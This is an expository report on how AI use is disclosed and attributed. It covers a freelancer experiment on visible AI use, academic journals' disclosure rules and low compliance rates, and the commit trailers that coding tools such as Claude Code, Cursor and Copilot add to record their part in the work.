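Hwang and colleagues suggest giving freelancers a way to report minor or permissible AI use without losing the contract. They also propose a "disclosure ladder", in which proofreading needs no disclosure, supporting work needs a short note, substantial contributions need a summary of the process, and fully automated work needs approval or an audit. They haven't tested either idea. Freelancers and clients would still have to agree on which level a task belongs to, and they did not agree on what counted as "minor" or "major".

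### When an evaluator can see the AI use

A client could have software record how much freelancers use AI instead of relying on what they say. Almog, an economist at Northwestern University, tested how such a record affects the work. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork for a half-hour job that paid $10, without telling them it was an experiment. The freelancers looked at 50 blurred pictures and chose which of 16 things each one showed, such as a bear, a clock or a truck. After they answered, an AI system gave its own answer. If the two differed, the freelancer could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's.

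The freelancers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. They also knew that 30% of them would be invited back to do the same task for $20, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. Almog told them that the specialist would score them only on how accurate they were likely to be if they did the task again with the AI's help.

A third of the freelancers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer:

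| Result | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, out of all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, out of pictures where the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55% | 56% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Freelancers who ended up more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The small difference in first answers could easily be due to chance, but the drops in switching and final accuracy are very unlikely to be due to chance. These drops were similar for men and women, and for newcomers and people with long histories on Upwork.

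Freelancers who knew the specialist could see their AI use spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but this didn't make them more accurate or better at recognizing when the AI was wrong. Almog took the results of the group whose AI use was hidden and reversed a random 14% of their switches to the AI's answer. This reduced that group's gain from the AI to almost exactly the gain of the group whose use was visible. Visibility therefore had about the same effect on accuracy as ignoring some of the AI's advice at random.

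No freelancer working alone was more accurate than the AI, and anyone who always accepted its answer would have got about 85% right. Freelancers therefore used the AI too little even when nobody could see them using it, and making their use visible reduced it further.

Almog's model describes the choice as a threshold. A freelancer who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever they are less confident in their own answer than in the AI's. If *κ* is the chance that the AI is right, the threshold is *κ*. If the freelancer also expects to lose points for switching, the threshold falls to

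*κ* − *λ*,

where *λ* is the expected penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers. With *κ* at 0.85 and *λ* at 0.36, for instance, the threshold is 0.49. Someone who is 60% sure of their own answer will then keep it, even though the AI is right 85% of the time. Under this model any penalty lowers accuracy, because it makes people keep answers they believe are more likely to be wrong.

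### Why reassurance didn't help

Freelancers might have held back from using AI because the specialist knew nothing else about them. Almog therefore told half of those whose AI use was visible that the specialist had been assured of their strong track record on Upwork. He expected this to reassure them at least partly, but it made no detectable difference. Freelancers who were shown the message spent longer on that screen, so they had probably read it. Some later said the message had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

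To find out what freelancers feared, Almog used the public feedback that clients leave on Upwork profiles. After the task, each freelancer chose one of three compliments to appear in their feedback. Those whose AI use was visible were told that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on AI more or less than average.

| Compliment chosen | AI use not mentioned in feedback | AI use mentioned in feedback |
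|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Highly skilled at such tasks | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confident in their own judgment | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Hard work remained the most popular compliment, but more than twice as many people now wanted clients to read that they were confident in their own judgment. Almog concludes that freelancers fear heavy AI use makes them look unsure of themselves. The instructions may have exaggerated the shift, because they warned these freelancers that heavy AI use might worry future employers and suggested that the compliment could help. But a later questionnaire supports his reading. Its 283 respondents ranked confidence in one's judgment as the least important of the three qualities to show clients in general, but the most important in work that involves AI.

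The freelancers could also ask to keep the AI comparison out of their public feedback, and about 30% did. Almog had promised to drop it for everyone if anyone objected, so it never appeared. Some freelancers who didn't object may have relied on that promise, so 30% may understate how many disliked having such a record on their profile.

### Freelancers as evaluators

The freelancers' fear seems well founded, at least if evaluators think as freelancers do. Almog had 93 of the freelancers he rehired score 20 profiles of other returning freelancers. Each profile showed the person's accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Each evaluator would be paired with one of the people profiled, most likely one they had ranked highly, and would earn 25 cents for each of that person's correct answers in the second job.

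An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Someone who got 80% right and switched on 20% of the pictures would score slightly higher than someone who got 90% right and switched on half. Evaluators who preferred the first person were choosing to earn less, unless heavy switchers did much worse the second time. The evaluators penalized switching even though all of them had recently done the same job with their own AI use visible.

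If two people both finish with 80% correct, the one who switched more often probably started with more wrong answers. An employer who cares about ability without AI could estimate it from the final score and the switching rate. But the evaluators' pay depended on ability with AI, so the more detailed record seems to have led them to focus on the wrong ability.

### How a visible record changes the work

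Visible attribution therefore changes how people work as well as how others judge them. A client who starts logging AI use will see less of it than there was before logging began, and may also get worse work. At the medical-device company with the monthly query target, employees instead inflated their AI use to satisfy headquarters. In both cases people adjusted the record to what they thought the evaluator wanted, so it became a poorer guide to how they would normally work.

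A visible record might improve work in which people accept AI output too readily. Almog's freelancers accepted it too rarely, so any further reluctance was bound to hurt their work. But being watched didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad, which is a reason to doubt that it makes people check AI output more carefully.

Sorting blurred pictures is very different from most freelance work. In this task the AI offered a single answer that people could accept or reject, whereas a freelancer who drafts a report with AI makes hundreds of small choices that no single figure captures. The loss probably won't be the same 2.7 percentage points in other jobs. It could be larger where clients are less clear about what they value, since Almog's freelancers held back from using the AI even though they knew that only accuracy counted.

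Almog suggests making individual choices less visible, or presenting AI use as a sign of adaptability. The first would protect the quality of the work, but a record that the evaluator never sees can't help anyone decide whom to hire. The second has some support from Hwang and colleagues, whose freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use when a client's policy encouraged it. Almog told his freelancers that the specialist cared about accuracy, but not that the specialist approved of using AI to achieve it. Clients who want honest records could easily try telling freelancers both.

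## Disclosure required by academic journals

Academic journals began requiring authors to disclose AI use in 2023, while freelance platforms mostly leave it to clients and workers to raise the subject. This makes academic publishing the longest-running trial of mandatory AI disclosure so far. Papers also serve as work records, because universities judge researchers largely by them.

### What authors must declare

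The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journal editors, took the position less than three months after ChatGPT's release that AI tools can't be authors. It also said that people who use AI for writing, images, or collecting and analyzing data must state in the paper which tool they used and how. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) expanded its guidance in January 2026. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should have authors disclose at submission whether they used AI, and those who did should describe how in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper.

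Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, has authors declare their use of AI in a separate statement in the paper. According to its *Generative AI policies for journals*, they should name the tool and describe its purpose and the extent of their oversight. They have to declare substantive AI changes to sentence structure or organization, but not basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. Elsevier also tells authors to keep a record of their AI use, such as prompts and tracked changes, in case an editor asks for it.

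The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, tightened its rules in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that authors must be specific when they disclose AI use, and that they may not use AI to generate references, opinion pieces or letters to the editor. Authors who disclose that AI drafted a letter now admit to breaking a rule, so fewer of them may disclose it, even if the practice remains as common.

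Journal policies allow severe penalties for hiding AI use. ICMJE warns that nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances. COPE now lists undisclosed AI use among the kinds of misrepresentation that justify retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A paper in one Elsevier journal opened with what looks like a chatbot's reply: "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic." The journal later retracted it for suspected undisclosed AI use and for duplicated text and images, according to Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*.

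### Why AI can't be an author

COPE's main reason for refusing AI authorship is that an AI tool can't take responsibility for the work. It also isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. For Elsevier, taking responsibility means that each author must approve the final version and make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy. For example, someone would have to explain how a reference to a nonexistent study got into the paper.

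The philosopher Neil Levy disputes this argument in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025). Levy agrees that AI can't take responsibility for a paper, but points out that in large collaborations, human authors often can't either. A statistician may be unable to defend the laboratory work in a paper with 30 authors. If journals still accept the statistician as an author, they need another reason to exclude AI.

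One possible reply is that authors only have to answer for their own part. Mirończuk (2026) accepts this in *When disclosure rules are not enough* but argues that AI still fails this test, because it can't understand or defend even its own contribution and can't bear responsibility for it. The claim about understanding and defending may get weaker as AI systems become better at explaining their work, but the claim about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable they are.

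An author's responsibility for a paper is only indirectly useful to an employer. An author's name identifies someone who will answer for the paper, but not necessarily who did the work. Elsevier's suggested declaration ends with the authors taking full responsibility for the content. Strong and weak researchers can sign that statement equally easily, so it doesn't help an employer choose between them.

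### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,000 papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), a Peking University study since published in PNAS, examined 5,114 leading journals to test what these rules have achieved. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Of the full sample, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could identify. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

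He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. AI favors some adjectives more than people do, so a rise in those words indicates how much of the text came from AI. If *α* is the AI share, the expected frequency of a word is

(1 − *α*) × its frequency in human text + *α* × its frequency in AI text.

Suppose an adjective makes up 1 in 1,000 of the adjectives that people write and 11 in 1,000 of those that AI writes. If it makes up 3 in 1,000 in this month's abstracts, the best estimate of *α* is 20%. The method picks the *α* that best fits all the adjectives together.

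This method estimates AI use across a group of papers but can't identify any single paper as AI-assisted. It can also mistake formulaic prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. But both kinds of writing existed before ChatGPT, so they can't easily explain why the estimates rose from 2023 onward. Three other methods, including a commercial detector, showed a similar rise.

AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without policies. This is weaker evidence about the policies than the paper's title suggests, because 96.8% of the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing. Their authors had no obvious reason to use less AI, except to avoid having to admit using it. Almog's freelancers did cut back when they knew an evaluator would see their AI use. Journal authors may have kept using AI because they didn't expect to disclose it.

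The comparison also has a weakness that He and Bu acknowledge. They knew which journals had a policy in 2025 but not when each had adopted it, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers in the study.

In the smaller set of papers with full texts, 75,172 were published since 2023, and only 76 of those disclosed help from AI with the writing. About two thirds of these were in journals with AI policies, and about 70% of the journals had such policies. There is therefore no sign that a policy made disclosure more likely, though 76 papers are too few to settle the question.

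The overall rate of 0.1% includes papers from early 2023, many of which must have been written before ChatGPT existed. By the first quarter of 2025 the rate had reached 0.43%. He and Bu estimate that roughly 17% of papers from that quarter showed signs of AI use, about 40 times as many as disclosed it. But their method can't distinguish light polishing, which some journals don't require authors to declare, from writing whole passages, so the ratio doesn't measure how many authors broke the rules.

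### Disclosures that never reach print

A search of published papers can miss disclosures because some journals collect them in the cover letter or submission system, where readers never see them. The count by He and Bu covered statements in the methods and acknowledgments, so it may have missed some in separate declarations like Elsevier's. It also left out AI help with coding or data, as well as papers whose full text they could not download.

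Two studies suggest that searching published articles in *JAMA Network Open* can miss many authors' disclosures of AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,251 articles published in the journal from January 2022 to March 2025 and found that only 15 (0.2%) disclosed help from a language model with the writing. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) counted how many authors declared AI use when 13 JAMA Network journals asked them at submission. At *JAMA Network Open*, 4.1% did, about 20 times the rate found in the published articles.

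Differences in what the two figures count explain some of this gap. The published articles include many from before ChatGPT, and the submission figure covers all kinds of AI use. Only a little over half of the uses reported across the 13 journals were for language, editing or drafting. These differences don't seem large enough to explain a factor of 20, so some authors who reported AI use on the submission form probably left it out of the published paper.

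BMJ Group has required every submitting author to disclose and describe any AI use since April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted the answers for 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 journals over the next seven months. Authors disclosed AI use for 1,431 manuscripts (5.7%). In 87% of those, they had used it to improve their writing. Only 3% mentioned collecting or analyzing data, and 1% writing code.

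The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) gives Europe's disclosure rate in this study as 31%, but that appears to be Europe's share of all disclosures. The share of European submissions that disclosed AI use would then be about 7%.

The American Association for Cancer Research has compared how often authors disclose AI use with how often software detects it. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran 46,500 abstracts submitted to the association's 10 journals through an AI detector, which estimates from the finished text alone whether AI produced it. The detector flagged AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024 but only 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can explain very little of the 23%. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that fewer than 25% of authors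 disclosed using AI. This presumably means authors whose abstracts were flagged, since a disclosure rate near 25% among all authors would roughly match the detection rate.

*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) found AI-use disclosures in 51 of 2,046 published studies.

| Researchers | What they counted | Share disclosing AI use |
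|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Papers published since 2023; writing help only | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Articles published from 2022 to early 2025; writing help only | 0.2% |
| Ans and colleagues | Studies published from January to July 2025 | 2.5% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Manuscripts submitted from September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Manuscripts submitted from April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
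| Evanko and Di Natale, with the share from The Scholarly Kitchen | Authors whose 2024 abstracts a detector flagged | Under 25% |

The figure for the cancer journals looks much higher than the others mainly because it leaves out authors who showed no sign of using AI. A quarter of the 23% of submissions that showed signs of AI use is about 6% of all submissions, close to the BMJ result. The rates also depend on when they were measured. In the JAMA Network study, the share of authors declaring AI use rose from 1.6% to 4.2% in 20 months. The higher rate Fourie found among economics working papers is more recent, from 2026.

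AlFayyad and colleagues note that in surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers say they use AI. Those surveys cover a researcher's work in general, and someone who uses AI every week may still write a particular paper without it. The detector results are a better comparison, and they also suggest that most authors who should disclose AI use don't.

### Why authors stay silent

Many authors fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. In an article for The Scholarly Kitchen, Avi Staiman, who owns an academic editing company and has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI, calls this fear the main reason authors don't disclose. Several editors and reviewers handle each submission, and one who dislikes AI can be enough to get it rejected. Staiman's company also gets a growing number of requests to remove signs of AI from texts, which is good evidence that some authors are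 deliberately hiding their use of it.

The disclosure penalty found in other kinds of work makes this fear reasonable, but how editors respond to disclosure is less clear. In the cancer study, manuscripts with AI-generated text were substantially more likely to be rejected before peer review. The Scholarly Kitchen treats this as bias against disclosed AI use. But Evanko and Di Natale sorted the manuscripts by what the detector found, regardless of what authors had disclosed, so editors may have been rejecting weaker papers. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that journals don't explain how they evaluate disclosures, so authors have to guess.

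Authors also seem cautious about what they disclose. The medical education statements averaged 43 words. Most named the tool and accepted responsibility, but described its use only in terms like "editing" or "translation". Ans and colleagues call this "safe" disclosure. Of the 51 papers, 42 came from countries where English isn't the native language, so their authors had an easily acceptable reason for using AI. They may also have used it more.

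Other authors may not know that they have anything to disclose. Elsevier asks authors to declare AI translation. AACR's (2025) rules for meeting abstracts require disclosure when AI produces new text, but treat AI translation of an author's own text much like an ordinary editing service. An author could therefore have to disclose a translation in an Elsevier journal but not in an AACR abstract. Even under Elsevier's rules alone, two careful people could disagree about whether rewording a sentence corrects its grammar or substantively changes its structure.

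AI is also becoming an ordinary part of other software. Staiman notes that many universities provide Microsoft programs with a built-in AI assistant, which authors can use without fully realizing it. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI help with a task he could have done himself. If everyone followed that rule, an employer could infer from a lack of disclosure that an author could have managed without AI. But authors would be judging their own ability without anyone checking.

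Journals rarely check disclosures, and some authors know it. *From Detection to Disclosure* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) reports that editors who suspect undeclared AI use have no uniform guidance on what to do. Detectors can't settle individual cases. Of the 15 *JAMA Network Open* articles whose authors said a language model had helped with the writing, one detector flagged only six. It may have missed the other nine, or AI may have contributed too little text to count. Even retraction deters few people if journals impose it only when the AI use is obvious, such as when a chatbot's greeting is left in the first line.

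No study separates these explanations, but they predict different answers to a direct question. Authors who forgot to disclose, or didn't know where to do it, would likely answer honestly when asked on a form. The higher rates at submission suggest that some do. Authors who fear stigma, or who think that polishing doesn't count, would likely still say no. These authors probably account for most of the nondisclosure, since only 5.7% reported using AI when BMJ Group asked in 2024, the year in which the detector flagged 23% of the cancer abstracts. Clearer rules would reduce confusion about polishing but not stigma, and the data can't show which matters more. AlFayyad and colleagues conclude that mandatory questions may have only limited value on their own.

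### Making silence easier to interpret

COPE and several scientific organizations are trying to replace journals' different rules with one global standard. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice et al., 2026), a draft published for consultation in July, proposes that authors disclose AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgment, or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. The test is whether another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand the research or judge its reliability. Authors generally wouldn't have to disclose spellchecking, grammar correction or polishing. They would classify the uses they do disclose under 18 tasks, from generating ideas to editing.

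This threshold would exempt much of what authors now declare, since most of the BMJ disclosures were about improving the writing. Journals could therefore receive fewer but more informative disclosures.

Weaver and colleagues also list four possible reasons a paper today may have no AI disclosure: its authors used no AI, used it in ways they considered minor, used it substantively and hid it, or never thought about disclosure. One proposed remedy is to require a statement from everyone, including those with nothing to declare, as many journals already do for conflicts of interest. Critics object that this requirement would add to authors' paperwork and single AI out as something shameful.

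A compulsory statement on AI use would mainly affect authors who had never thought about disclosing it, by prompting them to. It would also require anyone hiding AI use to make a false statement, which some people are less willing to do than stay silent. But it wouldn't stop a determined liar, any more than the free "written without AI" mark on a cover letter would.

### DAISY's guided form

Even willing authors can find it hard to write a useful disclosure. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) built an online form that asks authors how they used AI at different stages of the research and then writes a statement for them. The researchers based it on the policies of 11 publishers, statements in recent papers, and sessions with 11 academics who helped design it. Academics outside the researchers' field of human-computer interaction mostly wanted an easy way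 to follow the rules, while those within it imagined more elaborate systems that would log AI use.

In the evaluation, 31 authors wrote disclosure statements with and without DAISY. Those written with DAISY were on average 127 characters (about 20 words) longer, met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness, and separated AI's role in the research more clearly from its role in the writing. Authors preferred a version that let them edit the result. They felt no less comfortable with the more detailed statements, though with only 31 people the study could easily have missed a modest drop.

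The gain in completeness is expected, since the form has questions about each stage of the work, but it is still useful. A reader learns more from "AI helped plan the analysis" than from "we used ChatGPT". However, the participants had been asked to write a disclosure, so the study doesn't show that authors who now say nothing would start disclosing if they were given DAISY. Like other forms, it also relies on authors' honesty and memory.

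### Disclosure without evidence of judgment

Mirończuk argues in an October 2026 article that even a detailed and honest disclosure isn't enough for responsible authorship. The disclosure documents what an author used AI for, but the author must also have what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant, the ability to understand, justify and defend the particular claims in their own contribution.

Two researchers might ask an AI system for references on the same subject and disclose this in the same words, even if one reads every source, drops the poor ones and searches separately for others, while the other accepts the list as it is. In Mirończuk's terms, the first has delegated a routine task, while the second has delegated a judgment about which sources matter. Delegating a judgment can be acceptable if the researcher evaluates the result appropriately, for instance by testing code or comparing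 an interpretation with alternatives, but readers can't tell from the disclosure alone whether the researcher did so.

The draft global standard raises a similar question about how authors should describe their checking. They could write that they "reviewed and edited all AI-generated content", which could describe almost any amount of checking. Or they could write that one named author reran the analyses with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data. The second statement is more useful to an employer because it connects a person to a particular check, but it takes more work to write, and some researchers would find it excessive.

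Detailed evidence of checking might reduce the disclosure penalty as well, though nobody has shown this. Mirończuk cites an experiment in which 402 American laypeople put less trust in a researcher who delegated part of a study to a language model than in one who delegated it to a doctoral student. The participants learned nothing about how the researcher had checked the model's output, so it's unclear whether that information would have changed their minds. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, a general assurance that a person had reviewed the AI's work didn't prevent the loss of trust.

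Mirończuk wants universities to develop the necessary judgment through training and supervision, and doesn't propose another compulsory statement. That is consistent with the argument, since an AI system could also produce a written account of one's reasoning.

### From authors to applicants

None of these studies followed authors into hiring or promotion, so they don't show how a university committee treats a candidate who has declared AI use. A committee would also find most of the declarations hard to use, because a statement that "the authors" used ChatGPT doesn't identify which of them did. The BMJ submissions that disclosed AI use had 8.4 authors on average, and CRediT's list of roles has no entry for AI. A job applicant's portfolio usually has fewer possible contributors, so the same statement would be easier to interpret there.

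Journals and employers also need different information. A journal's readers need to know whether they can rely on the findings, and a disclosure rule can serve that purpose without revealing anything about the authors' ability. If AI cleans a data set correctly and the authors say so, readers have what they need, but an employer considering one of those authors for a data-cleaning job still doesn't know whether that person could have noticed a mistake.

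Job applications probably have the same enforcement problems. Any reader can report a published paper for decades, and the paper can be retracted, yet most authors still don't disclose AI use. Only a few people usually see a job application, and applicants risk much less by staying silent. An employer who simply adds a disclosure rule to a job advertisement should therefore expect little from it. The journals' experience suggests asking a direct question about specific tasks, with a clear threshold and a required answer, but even then many applicants who use AI would not disclose it.

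Employers do have the advantage of being able to talk to the person. Mirończuk's practical test of warrant is whether someone can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating the AI's output as sufficient justification. Journal editors can question authors in writing, but the authors can consult each other or an AI system before replying. An interviewer can ask an applicant on the spot why they chose one analysis over another and how they checked it. But Mirończuk doesn't require the person to be able to produce the delegated work from scratch, so an applicant who passes this test may still be unable to do the job without AI.

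## Attribution written automatically by coding tools

A tool that writes code can also record that it did so, which means programmers don't have to remember and declare how they used AI, as journal authors do. Many of these records are public, because open-source projects let anyone read their code and its history. Many of these projects use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. A programmer's history there serves as a portfolio that employers can inspect without asking.

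### How a trailer gets into a commit

Each commit, or saved change, has an author, a date and a message. The message can end with a trailer, a line in a fixed format such as "Co-authored-by:" plus a name and an email address. Programmers used trailers to credit each other before AI tools existed. A trailer is plain text, so anyone can add, change or omit one.

AI tools fill in these fields differently:

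| Tool | What it records | How to avoid the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Programmer as author, Claude model as co-author | Turn the trailer off, or replace it with other text |
| Cursor | A trailer naming Cursor | A user or a company administrator turns it off |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | Copilot as author, the person who assigned the task as co-author | Rewrite the commit afterwards |
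| GitHub Copilot inside Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor | Nothing by default, except for a few weeks in spring 2026 | Leave the trailer off |

By default, Claude Code's commit trailer names the exact model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and GitHub then lists Claude among the project's contributors, according to the developer blog VelvetShark. One setting turns the trailer off. According to Anthropic's guide, a setting in a programmer's personal folder applies to every project on that machine, while one in a project's folder also applies to teammates once someone commits the file. A team can therefore turn the trailer off for everyone with a single file. An employer who sees commits without the trailer can't tell whether the applicant, a teammate or an administrator turned it off, or whether the applicant didn't use AI.

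The order of the names also matters. When a programmer describes a task and an agent writes all the code, Claude Code lists the programmer as the commit's author, but Copilot's cloud agent lists Copilot. An employer who counts commits by author would give the programmer full credit for the Claude Code commit and none for the Copilot one.

Copilot's cloud agent also adds a trailer that links to the log of its working session, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). An employer could learn more from the log than from the names. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, cite research in which people guided agents or enforced a project's conventions more often than they edited the agents' code themselves. That guidance takes place in the conversation with the agent, which an ordinary commit doesn't include.

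Trailers can also disappear by accident. Many projects squash a contributor's commits into one when they accept the work, and the combined message may omit a trailer or apply it to code that a person wrote. Someone can remove a trailer deliberately by rewriting the commit, but this changes the identifier of that commit and every later one, which causes trouble for anyone who has already copied the project.

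### Searching GitHub for the names of AI tools

*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examined how programmers credit AI in 14,300 commits made between January 2023 and December 2025 across 7,393 GitHub projects. A program classified 29.5% of the commit messages, based on their wording, as explicit attribution, such as "generated by Copilot", and 1.0% as a vaguer acknowledgment of help. Another 64.8% only mentioned a tool.

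Explicit attribution appeared in 80.5% of commits that named Claude, compared with 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for Copilot and 8.6% for Cursor.

These percentages don't show how common AI use is, or how many AI users disclose it, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools. The paper reports "widespread AI usage (95.2% of commits)", but that figure is high because the search selected commits that mention AI. Many of the commits that only mention a tool may contain no AI-written code. One of Kraishan's examples is "Adding Copilot support", which a person could have programmed without AI. "Cursor" also means the blinking mark on a screen, so a search for it can turn up commits unrelated to AI.

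Kraishan also examined how other programmers responded, which was possible only for commits in a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss before a project accepts it. Of the 4,215 commits with explicit attribution, 311 were in one. Questions made up 38% of the comments on these, compared with 31% on commits whose message only mentioned a tool. The explicitly attributed commits also drew 21% more comments, but not detectably more formal reviews.

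Comments had nearly the same tone with and without explicit attribution, averaging −0.04 and −0.02 on a scale from −1 (all negative words) to +1 (all positive words). Kraishan concludes that other programmers are curious about AI-written code rather than hostile to it. The scale is crude, since it counts "bug" as a negative word and would not register a politely worded dismissal. The two groups also contain different kinds of work, and code that an AI wrote may raise more questions than a new menu item for Copilot, however it is labeled. Reviewers can also think less of a programmer without finding fault with the code, as engineers did in the experiment with identical code.

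### Defaults or choice

The gap between Claude and Copilot may arise because Claude Code writes the credit line itself, while for most of this period Copilot users in an editor had to type their own. Kraishan instead attributes the gap to different cultures around the tools, arguing that Anthropic's emphasis on transparency encourages people to credit Claude, while Copilot's suggestions feel like a normal part of the editor.

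The trend over time also suggests that defaults matter a lot. Explicit attribution rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% in late 2025. Most of that rise probably came from Claude appearing in more commits, rather than from programmers becoming more open. Claude accounts for about seven in ten explicit attributions in the sample, and its attribution rate stayed roughly level, while Copilot's reached only 7.4%.

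However, the 80.5% doesn't show that four in five Claude users keep the default. If Claude Code helps with 100 commits and programmers turn the trailer off for half of them, a search for "Claude" finds the 50 signed commits and misses the other 50, whose messages don't contain the word. The rate of explicit attribution among the commits it finds is then as high as if nobody had turned the trailer off.

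A better test would be to follow the same programmers before and after a tool changed its default. If most of them kept whichever default the tool set, the trailers would be weak evidence of their attitude to disclosure. No such study seems to exist, although one of the most widely used code editors changed its default in 2026.

### Copilot gets credit for human work

Microsoft released version 1.110 of Visual Studio Code (VS Code) on March 4, 2026 (Microsoft, *February 2026 (version 1.110)*, 2026). According to Rudra (2026), in *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, this version introduced a setting, off by default, that adds "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits with AI-generated code.

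In April, a Microsoft product manager proposed changing the default to "all", the broadest option. That setting adds the trailer after any interaction with AI, including accepting the editor's suggestion for how to finish a line. A colleague approved the change on April 16, and Microsoft didn't announce it to users.

Programmers soon found Copilot credited in their commit histories. In the online discussion *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, one programmer said that the editor had completed a single variable name, and another said they had accepted a correction to a typo. Rudra reports that the co-author trailer appeared even for people who had switched off the editor's AI features. VS Code added it after programmers had finished the commit message, so they couldn't see it before saving the commit. One programmer threw away a message that Copilot had drafted,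 wrote a new one and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

By early May, the engineer who had approved the change had apologized for not examining it closely enough. He said that some customers expect a code editor to label AI-generated code and that many similar tools do so. Microsoft turned the setting off by default again and fixed the bug that credited Copilot when nobody had used it. Both changes were due in version 1.119.

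That didn't correct the commits people had already made. At 3GPP, which develops standards for mobile networks, programmers opened a formal task, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to remove the false line from a single commit.

VS Code's trailers falsely credited Copilot on some commits where the programmer had turned AI off. On others, Copilot had fixed a typo, and calling it a "co-author" greatly overstated its part by the standards of the IBM employees surveyed about credit. A line-by-line record such as Agent Trace would at least have shown how little Copilot had changed.

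The fear quoted in the headline of Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* is reasonable if employers rate programmers lower for using AI, as the engineers in the experiment did. The errors also make it easier for people who did rely on AI to deny it. Anyone with a Copilot trailer from that spring can say the editor added it by mistake, and an employer can't easily tell whether that's true.

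### What projects ask contributors to declare

Some projects have their own disclosure rules. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found that 118 had a policy on AI. Of these, 92 (78%) allow contributors to use AI and 26 discourage or forbid it. Sixty of the 118 (51%) require disclosure, or 6% of all the projects examined, though others may keep their rules in places the researchers didn't search.

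Even the 51% is a little high, because Hora and Robbes count Electron, a tool for building desktop programs, among the projects that require disclosure, but the policy they quote only encourages it. Other policies ask for disclosure when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part, without defining those words, so contributors have to guess what they mean, like the freelancers who had to guess what clients meant by "minor tasks".

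A project called picoclaw is more precise. Every pull request must state one of three levels of AI involvement:

- **Fully AI-generated:** AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- **Mostly AI-generated:** AI produced a draft, and the contributor changed it significantly.
- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led the work, and AI made suggestions or wasn't involved.

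An employer could learn something from these levels because they describe what the person did as well as what the AI did. But the last level covers both people who worked alone and people who accepted AI suggestions throughout, so a programmer can't use this form to get credit for working unaided. And "reviewed and validated" is as vague as similar phrases in journal disclosures.

Projects want AI use disclosed mainly so that reviewers know what to check. AI has made contributions easy to produce, and maintainers, who run a project and decide which changes to accept, can't keep up. That also explains why more policies (74%) require a person to take part in and answer for the work than require disclosure. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tell people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI. Whether a programmer can do this is closer to what an employer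 needs to know than anything a label shows. Discussions of pull requests are usually public, so an employer can sometimes read how a programmer answered a reviewer's questions, although an AI may have written the answers.

A project's rules also affect how much a contributor risks by disclosing AI use. Deno, a system for running programs, requires disclosure and promises no penalty for using AI. Aseprite, a drawing program, refuses code that AI wrote or co-wrote. Someone who offers Aseprite a change made with Claude Code can get around the rule by turning off the trailer, so a strict ban makes commits without a trailer less trustworthy, much as clients' bans did for work without disclosures on freelance platforms.

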